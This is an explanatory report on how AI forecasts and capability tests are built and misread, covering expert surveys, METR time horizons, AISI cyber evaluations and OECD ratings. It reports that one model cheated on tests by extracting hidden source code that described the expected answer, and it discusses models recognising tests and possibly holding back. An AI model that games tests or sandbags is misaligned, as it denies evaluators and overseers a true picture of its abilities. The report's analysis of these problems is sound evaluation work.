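Nobody knows whether *k* is near three. It could even be below one, if researchers who find the worry silly are keen to say so. AI Impacts checked for bias in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. But it could not compare reply rates by views on risk, because it had no way to know the views of people who had not replied.

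LEAP has less trouble with unanswered invitations in any one month because it keeps returning to people who have agreed to take part, but its results depend on whom the institute chose. A fixed panel also lets the institute check each member's forecasts later, as with Cooke's seed questions.

### Tasks or occupations, years or probabilities?

AI Impacts tests the effect of wording by giving different versions of a question to different parts of its sample. The best-known experiment concerns the two questions from the beginning of this section. AI Impacts says that *high-level machine intelligence* exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Full automation of labour* is reached when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

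Respondents must ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury. They must also assume that science continues without major disruption, and consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi calls the definition of high-level machine intelligence a very high bar because "every task" includes physical work.

| Year of survey | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labour | Gap |
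|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

If machines could do every task, they could do all the tasks in every occupation, so full automation of labour should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. Yet the researchers put full automation decades later in each survey. In the 2016 survey, the combined forecast for high-level machine intelligence was 45 years away, while *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives a median answer of 100 years for full automation.

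AI Impacts says it does not know why the gap is so large. People asked about tasks may think of short, tidy ones like translating a letter, while people asked about occupations imagine a surgeon or a head teacher, with all the exceptions and responsibility that the job involves. That would be a reason to trust the later date more, but it is only a guess. Another possibility is that some respondents read "full automation" as something that has to happen in the economy. AI Impacts asks only what machines could do, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of such forecasts, describes the later date as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". A researcher filling in the survey quickly could make the same mistake.

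The effect of wording is much larger than the changes over time that usually make the news. Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years closer, from 2061 to 2042. In 2024, asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast date by 56 years.

AI Impacts has also compared two ways of asking for a date. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, respondents give the number of years until an event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. In the *fixed-years* version, they give the chance that it will have happened within set periods, such as ten or twenty years. The answers to both are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree, but the fixed-years version makes AI seem further away. In 2016, the median researcher asked for a number of years put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 40 years, while researchers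 asked for the probability at 40 years gave a median of only 30%.

One defence against this effect is to use both versions and combine the answers, as AI Impacts does, but the combined date then depends partly on how the analysts combine them. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that the analysts first turn each person's three answers into a continuous curve and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. In 2023, AI Impacts used gamma distributions, which have only two adjustable numbers and so usually can't pass through all three of a person's answers. The published year is where the merged curve reaches 50%, and may be one that no respondent named.

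Sometimes wording makes little difference. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that the project asked about extinction or similarly bad outcomes in four ways in 2023. One question limited the risk to the next 100 years, for example, and another asked about "extremely bad" outcomes in general. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other.

But all four asked for a percentage, and the form of the answer can matter more than the description of the event. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who gave the risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others gave the risk as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, and their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The examples may have pulled the second group's answers down, but very small numbers are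 also awkward to enter as percentages, and many people who think something is unlikely will write 1% or 5%.

An open question can give yet another impression. Portfolio mentions a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. These results are compatible, because a researcher can believe in a 10% risk of disaster and still worry more about faked videos. But a journalist could use the 3% to show that AI researchers are calm about extinction, or the 51% to show that they are alarmed.

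### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey led to a more basic disagreement about what the panellists' numbers meant. The Forecasting Research Institute described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outperforms every human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. A moderate scenario lies between them.

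The institute then asked the experts what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for AI's progress. On average, the experts predicted that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 28% the slow one.

No official statistic will show which scenario came true, so a direct question would never have had a definite answer. Asking about the panel's own vote in 2030 gives the institute an answer it can use to reward accurate forecasters.

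But in November 2025 the institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario by 2030. A critic soon made two objections.

One criticism was that the announcement left out the words "best match". Panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so anyone who expected less progress than the slow scenario described still had to pick it. Panellists could also choose the rapid scenario in 2030 because it was closer to reality than the moderate one, even if AI had not cured any cancers. A LEAP report author accepted this point and agreed to add the missing words, but defended the scenarios, saying that a longer list would have made the survey more tiring. The author also noted that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true.

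The other, more serious objection was that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability. An election forecaster may expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and be 90% sure that she will win. In the same way, two panellists may both answer that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, though one is almost certain of this and the other thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

The author at first maintained that the institute could present the results as probabilities, as long as it added the missing words. By 2 December, however, the institute had revised both the report and the announcement to state that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. The original version had already spread. In a December post about the panel, Wladawsky-Berger told readers that the average expert thought there was "only a 23% chance".

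A little algebra shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose a panellist gives probability *P* to the rapid scenario really being the best match. If it is, she expects a share *a* of the panel to recognise this and vote for it. If it isn't, she expects a smaller share *b* to vote for it anyway, because people judge AI differently. Her expected vote share is

*V = P × a + (1 − P) × b*,

which gives

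*P = (V − b) / (a − b)*.

With *V* fixed at 23%, her probability depends on how well she thinks the panel will judge:

| Votes for "rapid" if it is the best match (*a*) | Votes for "rapid" if it is not (*b*) | Her probability (*P*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 70% | 0% | 33% |
| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The vote share is guaranteed to equal the probability only if she expects the whole panel to vote correctly, which is unlikely when people already disagree about whether the slow scenario has happened.

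The question usefully measures what panellists expect their colleagues to think in 2030. If every panellist reports an average over the possible outcomes, the 23% is also the chance, in the average expert's view, that a panellist picked at random in 2030 will choose the rapid scenario. But some panellists may have answered differently. Someone who saw a 51% chance of a complete transformation and a 49% chance of hardly any progress could have answered 51% as an average or 100% as the most likely result.

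Organisers can get a probability and still let the panel decide by asking for the chance that more than half of the panel will choose a scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute asked this kind of question in the spring of 2026 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that outperforms a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. That is eight years later than AI Impacts' 2042, even though AI Impacts also included physical work, so a less demanding definition does not guarantee an earlier forecast when the people and the wording differ.

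### Rewriting a vague question

Most of these problems are easier to avoid when writing a question than to correct afterwards. Suppose a government wants to know:

*Will AI soon be able to do an accountant's work?*

One expert might say yes, thinking of sorting receipts, and another no, thinking of an argument with the tax office. They may agree completely about what AI can do. So the organisers should begin by choosing a piece of work that both experts would recognise:

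*Will AI soon be able to prepare a small company's annual accounts from its bank statements, invoices and receipts?*

The organisers also have to say whether "AI" means a system that people can use or one that a good team could build. If they want to score their experts, they should ask about systems that will exist. They also need to rule out a hidden human helper:

*Will any AI system on public sale soon be able to prepare, without human help, a small company's annual accounts from its bank statements, invoices and receipts?*

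The question should give a date, such as 31 December 2028, instead of saying "soon". The organisers should also publish the date on which the experts answered. In September 2026, the opinions in the latest AI Impacts survey were 21 months old, and the researchers may have changed their minds since.

The question also needs limits on cost and preparation. If an AI system could manage the accounts only after engineers had spent six months adapting it to one company, few businesses would call that doing an accountant's work. LEAP's instructions for the scenarios require that the computing cost no more than the salary of a suitable professional who spends the same amount of time on the task. Organisers can use the same limit and allow one week for setting up the system. They should also keep the test companies' records secret, so that nobody can prepare the system for those particular accounts.

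The question also needs a success rate. In its 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, which leaves much less room for argument than "can do software tasks". The organisers could require a system to get the accounts right for at least 80 out of 100 companies. They should also define "right", for example as having no errors that an accountant would have to correct before filing.

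The result of a test on 100 companies still depends partly on luck. A system that is right 75% of the time in the long run would have about a 15% chance of passing, if its errors are independent. With 400 companies and a pass mark of 320, its chance would be about 1%. The larger test costs four times as much. Organisers who can't afford it should tell the experts how many companies the test will include, because a sensible forecast depends on that number.

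Finally, someone has to decide whether a system has passed. The seller has an obvious interest in the result. A vote by the forecasting panel would avoid that, but panellists would then be predicting each other's opinions, as in the LEAP dispute. Accountants can judge the accounts directly. If the organisers mix in some accounts that people prepared, the accountants won't know which ones came from the AI system and can't be harsher on it. The organisers also have to run the test themselves or pay for it, since otherwise the date may pass without any evidence. The finished question might read:

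*On 31 December 2028, will at least one AI system on public sale be able to prepare a small company's annual accounts from its bank statements, invoices and receipts? To pass, a system must produce accounts with no error that needs correcting before filing for at least 80 out of 100 companies. It must do this without human help, after at most one week of set-up, and for no more in computing costs than an accountant's pay for the same hours. We will test the three best-selling systems on records that we have kept secret. Three independent accountants will mark the results without knowing who or what prepared them, and the majority will decide. What is the probability that at least one system passes? Please answer with a percentage.*

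The question is much longer than the original, so experts can no longer answer it in ten seconds. It is also much narrower. A system that gets 79 companies right fails, even if it would change the profession, and a system that passes may be useless for tax advice. The government wanted to know about accountants' work in general, so it would need several such questions about different parts of the job. The LEAP author made a similar point about the scenarios, describing the panel's surveys as a portfolio in which no single question covers everything. But every extra question takes up the panellists' time, and their answers get worse as they tire.

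Organisers who want to measure change also need to keep their wording the same from one round to the next. In 2019 another team, Zhang and colleagues, ran a follow-up to the first AI Impacts survey and reworded many of the questions, including the definition of high-level machine intelligence. The new wording may have been clearer, but AI Impacts notes that much of the data could not be compared directly with the earlier results. If organisers find a flaw after the first round, they can ask part of the panel the old question and the rest the improved one. Comparing the two groups' answers also shows how much the flaw mattered.

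## What can a test of one model show, and what does it miss?

Someone who tests an AI system, like someone who writes a forecasting question, must choose the tasks, how much help the system gets, how many attempts it has and what counts as success. The tester gets a measurement instead of an opinion, but other reasonable choices could have produced a very different result.

### From tasks to a score

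METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, is best known for measuring a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given reliability. METR measures length by how long a human expert needs. A 50% time horizon of two hours therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, although the model itself usually works several times faster. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation goes roughly like this:

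1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses estimates.
3. It tries the new model on a small set of practice tasks, picks a scaffold that suits it and fixes any spurious failures.
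4. It gives the model six separate attempts at each task in a larger set, with limits on time and on *tokens*, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.
5. Software and people look for attempts in which the model cheated, and reviewers decide how to score them.
6. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

The curve has the form

*p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵝ)*

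where *p(t)* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the software evaluations that Bengio and colleagues cite, the 50% horizon was about five times the 80% horizon, which corresponds to a *β* of about 0.86. With that value, a model would still succeed about 12% of the time on tasks ten times as long as its horizon.

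The horizon is an average over very different tasks. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved roughly a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and never solved another third. It solved the rest on some attempts but not others.

The result also depends on which tasks METR uses. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and changed the software that runs them. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR attributes most of these shifts to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. Task lengths are least certain for the longest tasks, because people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 that take eight hours or more.

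### How much can ten attempts show?

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

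One success would have proved that the model could finish the attack, but ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed. The table gives the range of true success rates that fit various results, at the 95% confidence level.

| Successes | True rates that fit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| 0 of 300 | up to 1% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |

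When a model never succeeds in *n* attempts, the upper limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 5%. A model with a true rate of 26% would still fail all ten attempts about one time in twenty, so ten failures can't rule that rate out. The other rows also have a lower limit. For three successes in ten attempts, the limits are about 7% and 65%, because a model with a true rate of 7% would succeed three or more times only about one time in forty, and a model with a rate of 65% would succeed three times or fewer equally rarely.

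Whether such a wide range matters depends on the decision. A company that wanted to use Mythos Preview to test its own defences would care a great deal whether the model succeeds 7% or 65% of the time. A government worried about attackers might care less, because even at a 7% success rate, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

Small samples also make it hard to compare models. A month later, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If the two versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time. A second simulated network, called Cooling Tower, provides better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it in 3 of 10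 attempts and the older one had never completed it.

All these calculations assume that the attempts are independent, and repeated attempts at the same task often aren't. Sixty failures in sixty attempts would normally put the upper limit at about 5%. But if those are six attempts at each of ten tasks, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the evaluator has learned about only ten tasks, and the upper limit for other tasks of the same kind is 26% again.

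### Why a score can be too low

A larger sample estimates the model's success rate more precisely for the set-up the evaluator chose, but the model might do much better with a different one. The difference between what a model achieves in a test and the best it could achieve is called the *capability elicitation gap*.

AISI's own test probably had such a gap. It let the model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the results were still improving at that limit, so AISI expects that a larger budget would have led to further progress. The older version of Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a network meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

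*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of academic AI tests, illustrates how small losses can compound. If each of nine weaknesses in a set-up leaves a model with 90% of its remaining performance, the model ends up with only 39% of what it could do. The paper applies this idea to Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on a set of programming problems, and arrives at 9.9% after nine downgrades, such as removing tools. The 9.9% figure is only an illustration, because six of the nine steps are estimates, the other three also involve switching to an older model, and multiplying the losses assumes that they are independent.

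The gap between two competent set-ups can be much smaller. When METR changed its testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks with both the old and the new version. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o3 did significantly better with the old version, but o3's horizon fell only from 94 minutes to 78 with the new one. So a test by an experienced evaluator may come fairly close to a model's best performance, while typing each question once into a chatbot may fall far short of it.

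A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and warn that evaluators could miss dangerous capabilities as a result. Better tools would not help if a model were holding back. Evaluators can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, but only if the developer lets them see it.

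### Why a score can be too high

A model may have seen the test questions, or even the answers, during training, which researchers call *contamination*. This can happen when someone publishes a benchmark online, or when researchers type its questions into a chatbot whose owner trains on users' conversations. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a 2024 audit of 255 studies, in which Balloccu and colleagues found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to models in a year. Exposure doesn't prove that a company trained on the questions, but outsiders usually can't check. METR keeps some tasks private and will run them only through services that agree not to store the data.

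Scores can also be too high because the tasks are easier than the work they are meant to represent. AISI's simulated network had no one defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access to the network.

METR acknowledges a similar problem with its own tasks, which have clear instructions and a definite right result. It found that models did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when a program checked it. The commentator Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this bias is general, because automatic scoring leads benchmark designers to choose tidy tasks and leave out the messier ones that make up much of real work. METR also warns that its human times are probably too long, because the people it hires know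 less about each task than someone who does that job every day. Such a person might finish a two-hour METR task much faster, which is another reason not to read a two-hour horizon as two hours of an employee's work.

### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can make a score too high or too low, depending on what the evaluator does about it. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

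| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours |

A hypothetical task shows how the results can differ so much. Suppose a model attempts the task six times, cheats in four attempts, and solves it honestly in one of the other two. Its success rate is 17% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if METR excludes the four attempts, and 83% if cheating counts as success. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on several of the longest tasks, which have the most influence on a high horizon. Excluding those attempts left METR with no data for some of those tasks, which is why the middle estimate has an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work.

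None of the three methods shows how the model would have done if it could not cheat. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model would have failed every time, though it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Leaving those attempts out avoids this assumption, but could make the score too high if the model cheated mainly on tasks it found too hard. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Extracting hidden source code is a real skill, but it isn't the one the task was meant to measure.

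The choice matters a lot. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the best models' time horizon has doubled about every four months. At that pace, an increase from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based that conclusion on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI progress. So when the test gave no clear result, METR's staff relied on expert judgement. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that readers should not regard the evaluation as formal oversight.

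### Tests of old models, conclusions about AI

METR and AISI usually test the newest models and say which ones they used. Academic researchers often test older models but describe their results as findings about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor published an audit of this problem in May 2026 and revised it in September. They searched a research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303. Of these, 18,574 tested at least one named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law or education. They used a language model to read the titles and abstracts, and two people checked a sample of its work.

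For each paper in the audit, Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model it tested with the best model available to the public at the time of the test. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score and sets GPT-5 at 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year, because the models researchers tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best models available.

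The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Only 18% of the papers whose full text was available gave the date of the test, so the audit usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. The median gap rises to 14.84 points if we assume no delay and falls to 3.83 if we assume a year's delay. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median was 3.52. These papers may be more careful work than average, but their result suggests that the headline figure could be too high. Many papers also name only "ChatGPT", which the audit usually counted as the old GPT-3.5 Turbo. A more generous reading lowers the median to about 9.

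About 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general instead of the model tested (95% interval 47.3% to 57.9%), and this was becoming more common. Papers also often left out important details of the set-up. Among those that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 2.2% said in the abstract whether it was switched on, and 21.2% did so in the full text. The audit found that 8.9% of papers in fields where a human comparison was expected had three problems at once: a model at least 12 points behind, a weak or poorly described set-up, and a general conclusion with no human comparison.

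A general conclusion drawn from an old model can be correct. The model's success at a task shows that AI can do it, but a failure leaves open whether newer models can. The audit counts general conclusions from both successes and failures, so the 52.5% is not an error rate.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers reporting failures had tested especially weak models. If anything, the models tested in papers with negative conclusions were slightly closer to the best ones (by 0.29 points, with an interval that includes zero). They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the reported failures would now be successes. They propose that researchers add about two sentences to name the exact model version, say whether their claim concerns that model or AI more broadly, and state whether reasoning was on.

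### When a benchmark becomes too easy

Even a well-run test of the newest model reveals little if the tasks are too easy. Once several models score close to 100%, the benchmark is *saturated* and can no longer show which of them is better. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

The usual solution is to write harder questions, but those may soon become too easy as well. In January 2026, METR more than doubled its number of tasks that take eight hours or longer, yet its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged set as nearly saturated. METR now warns that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. Other benchmark designers add questions continually, which also reduces contamination, but writing and checking them takes time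 and money.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), presented results relevant to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks make the test harder and less tidy, but no program can check whether an evaluation is useful, so METR has to rely on its staff's judgement, with the same risks of disagreement and bias as on any other expert panel.

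Evaluators can also learn more from easy questions by looking at how a model solved them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* describes an experiment with 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026. The researchers gave a language model pairs of transcripts from two models that had both solved the same easy problem, and asked it which transcript showed more ability. They then used models of known ability to predict from these comparisons how well each new model would do on harder problems.

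The predictions had 5.3 times less squared error than a simple baseline, so a typical error was a little less than half as large. But the baseline was easy to beat when AI was improving quickly, because it assumed that new models were no better on average than those from the previous six months. The researchers also tried the method in mathematics and in science for each half-year from early 2024 to early 2026, and it failed to beat the baseline in 4 of the 10 cases. The method had been calibrated on models that worked differently from the first reasoning models, and it badly underestimated those in early 2025, although a sudden jump like that is what evaluators would most want to know about.

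### Does a score need a theory?

Jo and Wilson trace many of these problems to evaluators who do not say what ability they are trying to measure. They give the example of an algorithm that detects a rare disease. Its purpose is clear, so evaluators count missed cases and false alarms rather than rely on overall accuracy. If 1% of patients have the disease, an algorithm that calls everyone healthy is right 99% of the time. With a general-purpose model the aim is less obvious, so Jo and Wilson want evaluators to state a *theory of capability*, an explicit account of how ability leads to right and wrong answers.

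Most benchmarks simply average the results, which treats every question as equally informative. *Item response theory*, a method from educational testing, instead gives the probability of a right answer as

*P = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* reflects the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how strongly success depends on ability. A badly worded question might have a low *a*, because weak models get it right almost as often as strong ones.

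Under this theory, two models can have the same average score but very different abilities. Suppose a test has four questions with *b* = 0, two of them with *a* = 2 and two with *a* = 0.5. Model A gets only the two with *a* = 2 right, and model B only the two with *a* = 0.5, so both score 50%. The most likely value of *θ* is 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B. On a new question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, the theory predicts a 70% chance of success for A and 30% for B.

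A different theory treats ability as a set of separate skills, and a hard task may require all of them. That fits the Cooling Tower test, where the older Mythos Preview could not get past the office systems. Averaging would give it a zero for completed attacks on industrial equipment. Under the skills theory, that zero shows only that the model lacked at least one skill it needed. AISI's transcripts showed where it got stuck.

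Stating a theory also gives other people something more definite to test than an unexplained average does. METR's curve assumes that each tenfold increase in the time a task takes people adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026) checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, and found it partly wrong. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's more flexible curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's.

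Still, some uses of a test need very little theory. A German publisher that wants to know how often a system answers its science questions correctly can draw 500 of them at random, run the system on them exactly as it plans to use it, and count the right answers. The publisher doesn't need to know whether the system "understands" science, as long as later questions come from the same source and the system doesn't change. AISI also didn't need a theory of hacking ability to show that Mythos Preview could complete the 32-step attack.

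The argument is much stronger when people use a score to predict performance on other tasks, such as when they infer from programming tests that AI could automate research. They are then assuming that the two kinds of task are connected, whether or not they say so. Stating the assumption does not make it true, and Jo and Wilson do not claim that any one theory is best. Several theories may fit a model's benchmark results equally well but predict different results on tasks that nobody has tried. Evaluators need results on some of those tasks to choose between the theories, or a good reason to think that one describes the model better.

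## What happened when the OECD put the same questions to experts and to models?

From 2016 to 2022, the OECD asked several groups of computer scientists whether AI could pass tests written for people. It then commissioned researchers to give some of the questions to the GPT models behind ChatGPT. Only 16 questions have both an expert rating and a GPT answer. But the OECD published individual experts' average ratings and an account of their discussions, so readers can see how a panel whose members mostly agreed still produced a misleading number.

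### Two rounds with a test for adults

The Survey of Adult Skills, or PIAAC, is the OECD's test for people aged 16 to 65. Its literacy part has 57 questions about texts such as job adverts and emails. Its numeracy part has 56 questions, many of which include a table, map or graph. Eleven computer scientists met for two days in 2016 and judged whether AI could solve each question after a team had spent one year and up to USD 1 million adapting existing techniques. They answered yes, no or maybe.

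In December 2021 another group of 11 experts, including six from the first meeting, rated the questions again in an online survey. This time they gave their confidence that AI could do each task, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, because "maybe" had caused confusion in 2016. Some experts had used it when they didn't know, and others when they thought AI probably could.

The OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023) turned these ratings into a score by majority vote. It counted 75% and 100% as yes and 0% and 25% as no, and ignored undecided experts. The score was the share of questions with a majority for yes, among those with a majority either way. If four experts said yes, three said no and four were undecided, the question counted as one that AI could solve.

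| Difficulty of the literacy questions | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 or below | 100% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% |
| Level 4 or 5 | 20% | 70% |
| All questions | 55% | 80% |

The OECD places people on the same levels as the questions, so someone in the middle of Level 3 gets about two-thirds of the Level 3 questions right. The average adult can answer about half of the whole literacy test. A score of 80% is better than a typical Level 3 adult would get, and only about 10% of adults in the participating OECD countries are above Level 3.

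The OECD saw the rise in the literacy ratings as a sign that the experts understood the task well, since language models had improved greatly in those five years. But the experts knew about that progress and often mentioned GPT models in their discussion, so they would probably have raised their ratings even if they could not tell which questions a model would get right. The six experts who took part both times went from 48% to 85%, so the rise was not just due to new panel members.

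### How AI seemed to get worse at numeracy

By the same method, AI's numeracy score fell from about 80% in 2016 to 66% in the follow-up. The second figure includes four specialists in AI and mathematics whom the OECD added in September 2022. Yet the experts' own discussion suggested that AI's numeracy had hardly changed. The six people who rated the test twice show where the drop came from. These are their average ratings, leaving out "maybe":

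| Expert | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ken Forbus | 51% | 98% |
| Jim Spohrer | 91% | 98% |
| Art Graesser | 21% | 59% |
| Ernest Davis | 19% | 48% |
| Jerry Hobbs | 98% | 95% |
| Vasile Rus | 70% | 2% |

Rus explained that in 2021 he had assumed a much more general system than before. Four of the other five had raised their ratings. If only these six had voted, AI's score would have risen at every level of difficulty, including from 54% to 93% at Level 3. Whether the OECD's figures show AI getting better or worse at numeracy therefore depends on which experts are included.

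The whole follow-up panel had the same problem. Of its 15 members, five gave average ratings of 20% or less and four gave 80% or more. One question that divided them shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much she can claim for her last trip. The answer is the miles times the rate per mile, plus daily expenses. Some experts said AI could answer it, because engineers could train a system on many similar tables. Others agreed this would work for the logbook, but said no because they doubted one system could handle this question and all the others.

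Both camps thought that engineers could build a separate solution for each type of question, but that a system with general mathematical ability was still out of reach. The OECD had told them to imagine one system for the whole numeracy test, but had not made clear whether that system had to handle only these 56 questions or any similar problem an adult might face.

Experts could disagree about the literacy questions in the same way. Some thought a system could find an answer by matching words in the question to words in the text, while others wanted it to understand what it read. But most of the literacy questions were plain text and resembled benchmarks the experts already knew. The numeracy questions came in more formats, and AI researchers had paid less attention to such problems. The standard deviation of the experts' average ratings was 35 points for numeracy in 2021, compared with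 about 15 to 17 for literacy and science.

This was not apparent from the experts' confidence. They answered "maybe" or "don't know" in 12% of their numeracy ratings, compared with 20% for literacy, so an organiser who looked only at how sure they were would have trusted the numeracy results more.

Majority voting then turned the experts' split into a score that looked precise. On average, only 62% of the experts who took a side on a numeracy question were in the majority, and a single vote often decided the result. At least two-thirds agreed on just 18 of the 56 numeracy questions, compared with 48 of the 57 literacy questions. The published score of 40% for the hardest numeracy questions is two out of the five that had a majority, so one expert's change of mind could have moved it by 20 points. Averaging the ratings would have avoided these jumps, but it would also have hidden how divided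 the experts were.

### What the OECD changed in its instructions

The OECD made several changes before the four mathematics specialists rated the numeracy test:

| Problem in 2021 | Change in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Experts disagreed about how wide a range of problems the system had to handle | They received a description of the skills behind the test, with nine sample questions |
| Some experts imagined a different system for each question | Each expert first described one system for the whole test and then rated that system |
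| Experts thought USD 1 million was too little | They could assume a budget like that of a major commercial AI project |
| A computer might fail because it could not click on an answer | Experts could assume a format that suited the computer |

The request to describe a system came from the first panel's discussion, where the experts' designs helped explain their ratings. One optimist proposed a program that sorts the questions by type and passes each to a specialised system. Engineers could already build this, but small changes to the questions might make it fail. Some pessimists were thinking of a single model that learns from text, images and other data together, which researchers were still developing.

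The four specialists understood the new instructions and had no trouble imagining a single system. Their ratings still had a standard deviation of 24 points, mainly because some counted the progress they expected during the year of development and one did not. The OECD concluded that future questions should use a shorter period. That would help, but it would also weaken the case for asking experts, because if the system has to work within a few weeks, somebody can adapt an existing model and test it.

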